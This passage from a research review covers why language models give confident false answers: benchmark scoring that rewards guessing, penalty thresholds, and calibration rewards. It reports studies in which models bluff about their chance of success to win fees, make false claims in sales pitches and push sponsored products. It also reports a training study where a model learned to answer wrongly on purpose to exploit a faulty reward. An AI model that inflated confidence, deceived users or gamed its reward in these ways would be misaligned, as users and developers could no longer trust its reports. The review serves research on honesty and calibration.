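| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini had higher accuracy once both models were guessing, so it had scored lower at first only because it abstained. It had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered incorrectly. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only about 9% of the extra ones it answered when told to guess.

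A model version that admits ignorance more often can look worse to a developer who compares versions by accuracy. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards and ten of the benchmarks behind them to find out how common this kind of scoring is. The benchmarks ranged from graduate-level science questions to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance.

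The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, the suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains invented facts. Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but ranks models mainly by accuracy.

### Errors that come from pretraining

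Scoring can explain why a model answers instead of abstaining, but not why it lacks the right answer. Some errors begin in pretraining, before any test rewards a guess. As the birthday result showed, a model tends to get facts wrong if they appear only once in its training text.

Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. They prove that, apart from some small corrections, a pretrained model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it would missort statements. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays are harder because they follow no pattern, so a model that has seen someone's birthday only once, in an obituary, has little basis for telling the right date from a wrong one. Country capitals follow no pattern either, but models rarely get them wrong because they appear so often.

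A false answer may therefore come from missing knowledge, a reward for answering, or both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them experimentally.

### How sure is sure enough?

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

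p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The last column of the table applies the rule to the merger adviser, who believes approval is 60% likely.

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score from predicting approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

She should predict approval when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 3. A test can create the same thresholds by giving no points for wrong answers and partial credit for abstentions. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

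The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing a lift's weight limit. OpenAI's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't quantify the differences. The ranking therefore doesn't determine whether a model that is 60% sure should answer. Kalai and colleagues propose solving this by stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*.

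Testing a model at a single threshold shows little about its confidence, because a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer when the penalty is 3. Repeating the question with different penalties narrows the range. If a model follows the rule and answers at a penalty of 1 but not at 3, it is between 50% and 75% sure.

### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a penalty would change which version of a model scores higher. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows average scores per question.

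| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced every model's errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The safeguard improved every score when the question stated a penalty of 1.

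Subtracting a point for each error was enough to reverse the result. The safeguard helped all four models even when the researchers didn't tell them about the penalty. Telling the models let them adapt to it, and GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The safeguard also helped when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

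At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when it was at least 90% likely to be right. The model may have overestimated its chances, or it may not have applied the rule.

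### Do models apply the rule?

Moon (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

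Without the added line, the models abstained slightly less when the threshold was higher, the opposite of what the rule requires. The same model answered some questions at a high threshold after declining them at a lower one, which is inconsistent if its estimate of its chance of being right stays the same.

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether it would give the answer or abstain under the stated rule. The model only had to compare two numbers. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

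Larger models respond better to the threshold, and the four in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as it rose. But Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and others in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, which is far too cautious unless it had almost no chance of answering those correctly. Moon also discusses *I-CALM* (2026), which stated payoffs in the prompt without retraining the model. Its results depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors, although increasing either should make a model more cautious.

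A developer could instead apply the threshold outside the model. A program would take the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, correct that estimate using past results, and withhold the answer if the corrected figure fell below the threshold. A higher threshold would then never lead to more answers, but the correction may not work on new kinds of question. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method scored worse at the 75% threshold than giving the model the option "I abstain".

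### What an answer key can't see

An accuracy test checks a model's answer against the right one but does not measure how confidently the model states it. Human raters notice that confidence, though they may not know whether the answer is right. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to a treaty dating from 1974. The table compares the expected scores for three replies if the test grades only the date. The last column is a rough ranking based on earlier findings that users dislike refusals and that raters choose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones.

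| Reply | Accuracy test | Test with a penalty of 1 | Rater who can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | Least liked |
| "Possibly 1974" | 0.2 | −0.6 | In between |
| "1974" | 0.2 | −0.6 | Most liked |

The accuracy test rewards the model for guessing, but only the rater rewards it for leaving out "possibly". A developer who uses both can therefore end up with a model that states its guesses as facts, even if neither alone would have produced one.

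A penalty for errors only partly fixes this, because the second and third replies still score the same. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (correct, incorrect and abstaining) are deliberately simple and leave out hedges such as "I would guess".

The two blind spots can also overlap, because language models mark many tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that these models give higher scores to longer answers and often miss subtle factual errors, so they sometimes mark fluent but false answers as correct. A test marked this way can reward answers for sounding convincing, much as a hurried human rater does.

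### Leaderboards that penalize errors

Some leaderboards now penalize wrong answers. One is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, which has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models gain a point for each right answer, lose one for each wrong answer and neither gain nor lose points for abstaining. The net score is this total converted to a scale from −100 to 100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

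Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy alone, with 68%. The site also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. The rest of the table follows from the published figures if partly correct answers count as neither right nor wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score (penalty of 1) | Score with a penalty of 3 |
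|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much a mistake matters, and even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses their order. The last column assumes that both models would give the same answers under a higher penalty, but they might answer differently if the question stated the penalty.

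Models have improved on this measure since November 2025, when the first version of the test appeared and leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took first place on that version with a hallucination rate of 88%. It led because it answered more questions correctly, but it rarely declined to answer when it didn't have the correct answer. The two versions use different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, although the newer set is harder for most models. The improvement doesn't show that the leaderboard caused developers to change their training.

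Penalties still play a small part in the company's headline ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucinations 5%. The penalty is stricter than its 5% weight suggests, because the hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so each error counts for more when a model gets most questions right. With Gemini 4 Carbon's figures, an extra guess would raise the index only if it had more than about a 58% chance of being right.

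However, tests that make up half of the index grade each attempt only as pass or fail. One of them, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, prompts models to state their confidence but doesn't count it in the score.

A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs outside the index uses another kind of penalty. A document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material invented claim. This discourages a model from adding doubtful details to good work, but a wholly invented document still scores no worse than no document.

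### Can better scoring solve the problem?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that changing how tests are scored can't stop language models from giving false answers. In their view, a model continues text plausibly, can't tell whether facts support what it writes, and must always produce something. They propose a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of knowledge and blocks any claim that fails. They report that this program prevented every false answer in their tests.

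No penalty can supply a fact that a model never learned, and the result on pretraining supports Ackermann and Emanuilov on this point. But a model can abstain without having learned the answer. They reply that abstention is just another pattern of text, which a model produces with no check on whether it is warranted. GPT-5-mini's abstentions were still informative, since it did much worse on the questions it had declined when it had to answer them. Ackermann and Emanuilov's own remedy works only where someone has built a store of knowledge that covers the question.

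People rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that, for this reason, tests without a stated penalty for wrong answers are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain whenever a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing in every other conversation.

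## Does a model inflate its confidence when it gains from being chosen?

At least one model does. When a prompt offered it a fee for each task a user gave it, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks where it had evidence that it would probably fail. But the prompt also described the model as "strategic", and the figure was as high as 86% with other wording.

Training can make a model overstate habitually, whatever it stands to gain. El and Zou found that their trained models misrepresented products even when instructed to stay truthful. To test whether a model responds to an incentive, researchers have to keep the model fixed and vary what it gains, as they would with a human adviser.

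### A fee for every delegated task

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti model this incentive in *The Confidence Game*. In each of two rounds, a user has a task worth 1 to her if completed. She can do it herself, which takes 0.5 in effort, or pay an AI agent 0.1 to try. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it (an 85% chance of success) or hard (15%), and reports one of those two figures. It keeps the fee even if it fails. The user is better off delegating only if the chance of success is above 60%, so she wants to delegate only the easy tasks.

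She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or is strategic and reports whatever earns the most fees. She also doesn't know whether it is able, with 80% of tasks easy for it, or less able, with only 20% easy. She learns whether the agent would have succeeded only if she delegates. A confident report therefore leads to a check on the agent in this game, whereas Sah and colleagues found that confident advisers made people less likely to check.

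Even so, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Suppose the user believes every report. An agent reports 85%, so she delegates the task to it. If the agent fails, she blames bad luck, because she believes that only easy tasks get high reports and that any agent fails 15% of easy tasks. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim 85%, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

In the last round the agent has no reason to protect its reputation, so a strategic agent claims 85% on every task if the claim can get it hired. The user may delegate even knowing this. If she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not, two-thirds of high reports still come from easy tasks. Her chance of success is then 62%, just enough to make delegation worthwhile.

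### When a bluff is worth the risk

In the first round, a failed bluff can cost the agent its next fee. Suppose the agent gives the current fee a weight of δ and the next one a weight of 1 − δ, and the user expects strategic agents to bluff on every hard task. With the same even beliefs, she would stop trusting an agent that failed. She would trust one that admitted to a hard task, because only honest agents do that. In units of the fee, the agent's two choices on a hard task are worth

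bluff: δ + 0.15(1 − δ)

admit: 1 − δ

Bluffing is worth more if δ is above about 0.46. Arghal and colleagues prove that, above this threshold, inflating every report is the unique equilibrium when the user delegates if and only if the report is high. With these beliefs, a more patient agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. It can't stop bluffing altogether, because the user would then go back to attributing failures to bad luck, which would make bluffing safe.

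A good reputation makes the problem worse. If the user is 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is capable, she will still trust it after a failure, so a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

The theory also allows under-reporting, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority and takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Strategic agents then report easy tasks as hard and some hard tasks as easy. Because honest agents always report easy tasks as easy, strategic agents can reverse the meaning of a report only if they outnumber the honest ones. The theory therefore mainly predicts overprecision, and predicts underconfidence only alongside it.

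### One model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so any difference between that figure and its report was misreporting rather than a sincere mistake. The user existed only in the prompt, which described her as rational and stated her current beliefs about the agent. The researchers varied those beliefs and the weight on the current fee, and collected 3,999 valid reports across 100 combinations.

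The model bluffed on 56% of hard tasks by reporting 85% confidence, and it reported 15% on only 2% of easy ones. Bluffing rose from 50% to 65% of hard tasks as the weight on the current fee rose from 5% to 65%. This rise is the best evidence that the model responded to the incentive, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Most of it came between weights of 45% and 65%, which fits the theoretical threshold of 46%. But bluffing rose just as much in cases where the agent's reputation would have survived a failure, even though the theory predicts that the agent will always bluff in those cases.

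With a weight of 65%, the model bluffed on 72% of hard tasks in the cases where the theory predicts 100%. It had to state the payoff it expected from each report, and these figures suggest why it bluffed less than predicted. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put its chance of being hired at 68% on average. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected less than half of that fee. When its stated payoffs favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. If the stated payoffs reflect how it decided, the shortfall arose because it underestimated the user's trust, and a model that estimated her trust more accurately would bluff more.

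The wording of the prompt affected how often the model bluffed at least as much as the fee did. The table shows the share of hard tasks on which it bluffed under five versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Bluffs |
|---|---|
| Payoffs, and a statement that a strategic agent's report need not be true | 86% |
| The same, and a statement that the user is rational | 83% |
| The same, and a request to predict the user's response | 71% |
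| A rational user, and an instruction to work out the effects on both rounds | 62% |
| A rational user, and a request for the expected payoff from each report | 56% |

The headline figure is the lowest of the five. Every version told the model that honest agents always tell the truth and strategic ones need not, then assigned it the strategic role, which comes close to permission to lie. The researchers report no version that offered the fee without the role, so we can't tell how often the model would have bluffed for the fee alone.

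### Questions it had to answer

In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and judged its own chance of being right. It answered each question once with no mention of a game and once inside the game. The table covers 1,088 of these pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
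| Overconfidence (points) | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong (points) | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy when at least 90% confident | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about 3.5 points of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers couldn't explain, so it would be wrong to treat the whole increase as strategic.

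The loss of information is more revealing. In the game, 56% of the reports gave exactly 100% confidence, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well. When the model had reported less than 60% confidence on a question asked plainly, it reported at least 60% in the game about 65% of the time. Some of those reports would probably have risen anyway, because the researchers chose questions with low first figures and the model's figures vary between attempts.

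### What the user loses

The bluffing rate in the first experiment is high enough to cancel the benefit of having an agent. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and a strategic agent bluffs on 56% of the hard ones. If its reports were true, the user would gain 0.25 from delegating each easy task, or 0.125 per task overall. But she loses 0.45 whenever she believes a bluff, and the agent bluffs on 28% of all tasks, so if she believes every bluff she loses an average of 0.126 per task.

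Knowing how often the agent bluffed would hardly help her, because she still couldn't tell which high reports were true. She would put the chance of success after a high report just below 60% and do all the work herself.

Arghal and colleagues calculated the full results over both rounds for a mix of honest and strategic agents. A user who took reports at face value lost 68% of the gains from delegation. No user could have recovered 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer carried the necessary information. She could have avoided the other 29% by allowing for the bluffing. If every agent was strategic, she was better off without them unless at least 64% were able.

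These figures depend on the researchers' assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. The researchers measured only first-round reports.

### A shift that a listener can undo

Misreporting doesn't always destroy information. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in the position of Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser and collected 39,569 messages. The researchers told each model which figure between 0 and 1 was right for the listener, and how much higher its own preferred figure was.

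With a bias of 0.12, the theory allows only two credible messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The models instead tended to give an exact figure with their bias added, such as 0.52 when the right figure was 0.40. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages averaged 0.96 at the smallest bias and 0.82 at the largest, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 in the theory's most informative equilibrium. These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format.

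A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the right figure. In the Confidence Game, a bluff on a hard task looks the same as a true report on an easy one, so the user can't make this correction. That difference comes from the reports the two games allow, and it doesn't show that the models in the second study were more honest. Someone who heard a single message and took it literally would choose 0.52, the figure that benefits the model most. The message may not be a lie, because a bare number can also be read as a recommendation.

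Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or that honest communication was important, made almost no difference. The four newer reasoning models could be vague when prompted. When the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium had, they named a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did.

But the models would have done worse by sending the vague equilibrium ranges than by disclosing everything, because the listener was a statistical program that had learned how each model's messages related to the truth. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

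### Competing for a client

Neither game has a rival, but the merger adviser had rivals for her contract. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pitch for jobs against a competitor. Each model received a private profile that didn't fully meet the client's needs. In one case, a junior developer needed 21 days for a job due in 14. By default, the researchers told the models to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, without mentioning deception. Even without a "strategic" label, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single pitches. Explicit permission to mislead raised this only to between 90% and 98%.

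The study measured false claims about price, time and skill rather than stated confidence, and the models had something to win in every condition. It also doesn't show whether the false claims helped them win. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, yet the reported win rates for single pitches are 12% or less on both sides.

A model can also win work because it is overconfident, even if no reward made it so. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 programming tasks, and offered no reward for a high estimate. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 93% and GPT-5.2's was 63%, though each completed 81% of the tasks. The researchers then turned the estimates into bids in a simulated auction where a failure cost the bidder $2 and buyers would pay at most $1.

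Ignoring computing costs, a bidder that is 81% sure needs about $0.48 to break even. At 93% it needs $0.15, and at 63% it needs $1.16, which is more than any buyer would pay. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%. A buyer who sees only the winning bids could think the models had inflated their confidence to win, but they had no reason to, and most of them underestimated themselves.

### Does a stated fee resemble real use?

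Users rarely offer a model a fee in their prompts. Arghal and colleagues argue that the motive need not be explicit, because training on human feedback can produce similar behaviour. That may be true, but their experiment writes the motive into the prompt, so it doesn't test whether training has this effect.

Businesses can write such motives into their chatbots. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) notes that third-party chatbot plugins run on more than 10,000 websites, and that developers train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), ten open models with a commercial prompt recommended the sponsored option 47% of the time on average. The rate fell to 1% when the user added a short request, such as one for a neutral comparison.

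Knowing about the sales motive may not protect buyers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that more than half of participants chose a sponsored product after learning that the chatbot would promote some of the items. Both experiments examined which product a model recommends, but neither measured its stated confidence.

The Confidence Game applies less well to a general-purpose assistant. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that such an assistant has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue, and that merchants who want a salesperson should use a separate, openly commercial agent.

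The closest match may be a market in which AI agents hire each other. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes public directories where agents advertise their skills to other agents that can't inspect them. Every provider has an incentive to describe its agent generously. If the provider writes the advertisement, the agent may report its confidence honestly on every task and still win work because of the provider's inflated claim.

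## Which scoring rules make honest confidence the best reply?

Any strictly proper scoring rule makes honest confidence the best reply, provided that the speaker cares only about the score and can't change whether her claim is true. A model in training can change whether its claim is true, because it chooses the answer as well as the confidence, so a Brier reward on its own can teach it to give wrong answers on purpose. This problem has a simple fix. In approval decisions and contests, the speaker cares about something other than the score. The fixes there have larger drawbacks, since one leaves the reports inflated and others make it harder to find the best forecaster.

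### The curve behind every proper rule

Brier's rule is one of infinitely many proper rules. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, sets out a result that goes back to Savage and that Gneiting and Raftery later generalised: every proper rule comes from a convex curve, one that bends upward. For a yes-or-no question, take such a curve G, with slope G′, and pay a forecaster who reports r

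G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens

G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not

If she believes the probability is q, she expects to receive

G(r) + (q − r)G′(r)

This is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at r. A curve that bends upward lies above every such line except at the point where they touch, so only the line that touches at q reaches the curve there, and she does best by reporting q. Any other report lowers her expected score by the gap between the curve and the line at q.

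For Brier's rule, the curve is −q(1 − q) and the gap is (r − q)². The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The table shows how much the merger adviser, who believes approval is 60% likely, expects to lose by misreporting under each rule.

| Stated confidence | Loss under Brier's rule | Loss under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
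| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 0.16 | Unlimited |

The two scores use different units, so their values can be compared only within a column. Under Brier's rule, an adviser who already claims 90% loses little more by claiming certainty. Under the logarithmic score, each step toward certainty adds a larger penalty than the last, and a single false claim of certainty brings an infinite penalty that no later forecast can offset. The logarithmic score also penalizes her more for overstating her belief by 30 points than for understating it by the same amount.

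Under any proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, but two proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, for which one forecaster says 90% and another 51%. On average, the second scores better under Brier's rule, while the first scores better under the spherical rule, which is also proper.

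### Wrong on purpose

Unlike the merger adviser, who can't affect what the authority decides, a language model that answers a question and then states its confidence can make sure that its answer is wrong.

Suppose a developer rewards a model only with the negative of its Brier loss. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, it receives −0.24 on average for honestly stating 60% confidence. If it instead gives a useless answer that is certain to be false and states 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated and receives 0, the highest possible reward.

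Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add one point for a correct answer. A model with a probability p of being right that reports p then expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²

With a 60% chance of being right, honest effort scores 0.36 on average and a deliberate error still scores 0. The reward also rises with p, so the model should always give the answer most likely to be right. Adding a point for correctness does not fix the logarithmic score in the same way. At 60%, the average logarithmic penalty is 0.67, so honest effort scores −0.07 on average even with the added point. A deliberate error scores higher until the chance of being right reaches about 65%.

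Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe in general. Let a model that states confidence c earn f(c) if its answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. Their conditions amount to these:

c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0

f never falls, and g never rises, as c increases

f(0) ≥ g(0)

The first two conditions make the reward proper, meaning that a model whose chance of being right is c can't raise its average reward by stating a confidence other than c. The third removes the reason to fail on purpose. When a model reports honestly, its average reward changes at a rate of f − g as its chance of being right rises, so a right answer must earn at least as much reward as a wrong one given with the same confidence. This difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so the third condition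 only needs to be checked at the lowest confidence.

Damani and colleagues' reward only just passes this test, because an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether right or wrong. If a developer doubled the Brier penalty to improve calibration, a right answer given with zero confidence would earn −1, and whenever the model's chance of being right was below 50%, it would earn more on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

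Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the tests with penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A model could take many such tests at once, each with its own threshold, and its stated confidence would decide which ones it answers. For example, a model with a stated confidence of 60% would answer every test with a threshold below 60% and abstain on the rest. Damani and colleagues' reward is the weighted average of the scores on all these tests, where a threshold t has the weight 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count for more. One confidence figure can therefore replace a series of questions with different penalties.

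### Giving up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with several rewards to see whether models exploit a faulty reward in practice. They did not divide by the standard deviation, a step that had made forecasts too extreme in earlier experiments. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on the easier problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, and on reading questions from HotpotQA after the researchers removed two of the sources at random.

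| Reward | Honest effort pays if the chance of being right is | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with sources removed, easy | HotpotQA with sources removed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Any | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | Any | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | Above 50% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | Above 65% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
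| Brier alone | Never below certainty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the Brier reward alone, the model stopped giving any correct answers. With the double penalty, it lost more than half its accuracy on the hard reading questions but less than a sixth on the easy ones. The theory predicts this pattern for a model that stops trying to answer questions it is unlikely to get right. Some of its replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of zero.

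The thresholds alone don't seem to explain the full collapse on DeepMath, because a model trained for correctness gets 53% of the easy problems right. Perhaps the model learned to give up before it learned to solve them. But on ordinary HotpotQA questions, the double penalty lowered accuracy by less than one point, so a developer who tested it only there would not have noticed a problem.

The logarithmic score becomes usable if the developer reduces its penalty. When the penalty was cut to about a fifth of its size, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained for correctness. In theory, this reward is safe as long as stated confidence stays above about 0.5%.

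Safe rewards can also differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. One reward in the study penalizes a model with a 60% chance of being right more than three times as heavily for saying 90% as for saying 30%. Rewards of this kind generally produced less overconfident models, but this one also reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%, although it gave the model no incentive to fail on purpose.

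### What a calibrated reward changes

Damani and colleagues tested their combined reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing paragraphs needed to answer some of them. They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and school mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks (points) |
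|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the error, while training for correctness alone made calibration worse.

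A model that gave 62% confidence every time would also have been calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. The model with the combined reward scored slightly better, at 0.21, so its confidence carried a little information. It was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one in 69% of comparisons. For the model trained only for correctness, the figure was 50%, the same as guessing.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, although the model also learned, as instructed, to analyze its uncertainty in writing before giving a figure. The correctness-only model's calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34 when the researchers asked it for the same analysis. The model trained with the combined reward still had an error of only 9 points when they told it to skip the analysis.

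Results were similar on familiar mathematics problems, where the calibration error fell from 26 points to 10 and accuracy barely changed. On unfamiliar tasks, the error fell from 49 points to 25, but accuracy was 50.9%, below the correctness-only model's 52.5%. A version first trained on examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the lowest error on unfamiliar tasks, 18 points, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra stage made it lose some of what it had learned.

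An error of about 20 points on unfamiliar tasks is still large. In separate attempts at the same question, the model sometimes gave several incompatible answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%. A user who asks about something outside the training material should still expect overconfidence, though less of it.

These rewards compare stated confidence with the truth. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, mainly compare it with the model's internal confidence, which they estimate from how well several sampled answers agree. This is closer to honesty in the economists' sense, because it rewards a report that matches the belief. A client couldn't pay a human adviser this way, because he can't sample her opinion ten times. The researchers found that training on one dataset made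 stated and internal confidence agree better across ten tasks, without a loss of accuracy. But a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample would be faithful if it said it was sure, so their reward also includes terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer who only needs a model to decide whether to answer or abstain can build the penalty for errors into training. Moon found that stating the penalty in the question often has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) therefore train a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They call this method Reinforced Hesitation. As in a test with the same penalty, the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), and it never gains from a deliberate error.

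They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics. The last two columns of the table apply a penalty of 1 or 10 to the published shares of right and wrong answers.

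| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | Score per 100 questions, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed three-quarters of the errors but lowered the share of right answers by about 26 points. The penalty of 10 is better than training without a penalty if an error does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, but it is better than a penalty of 1 only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm.

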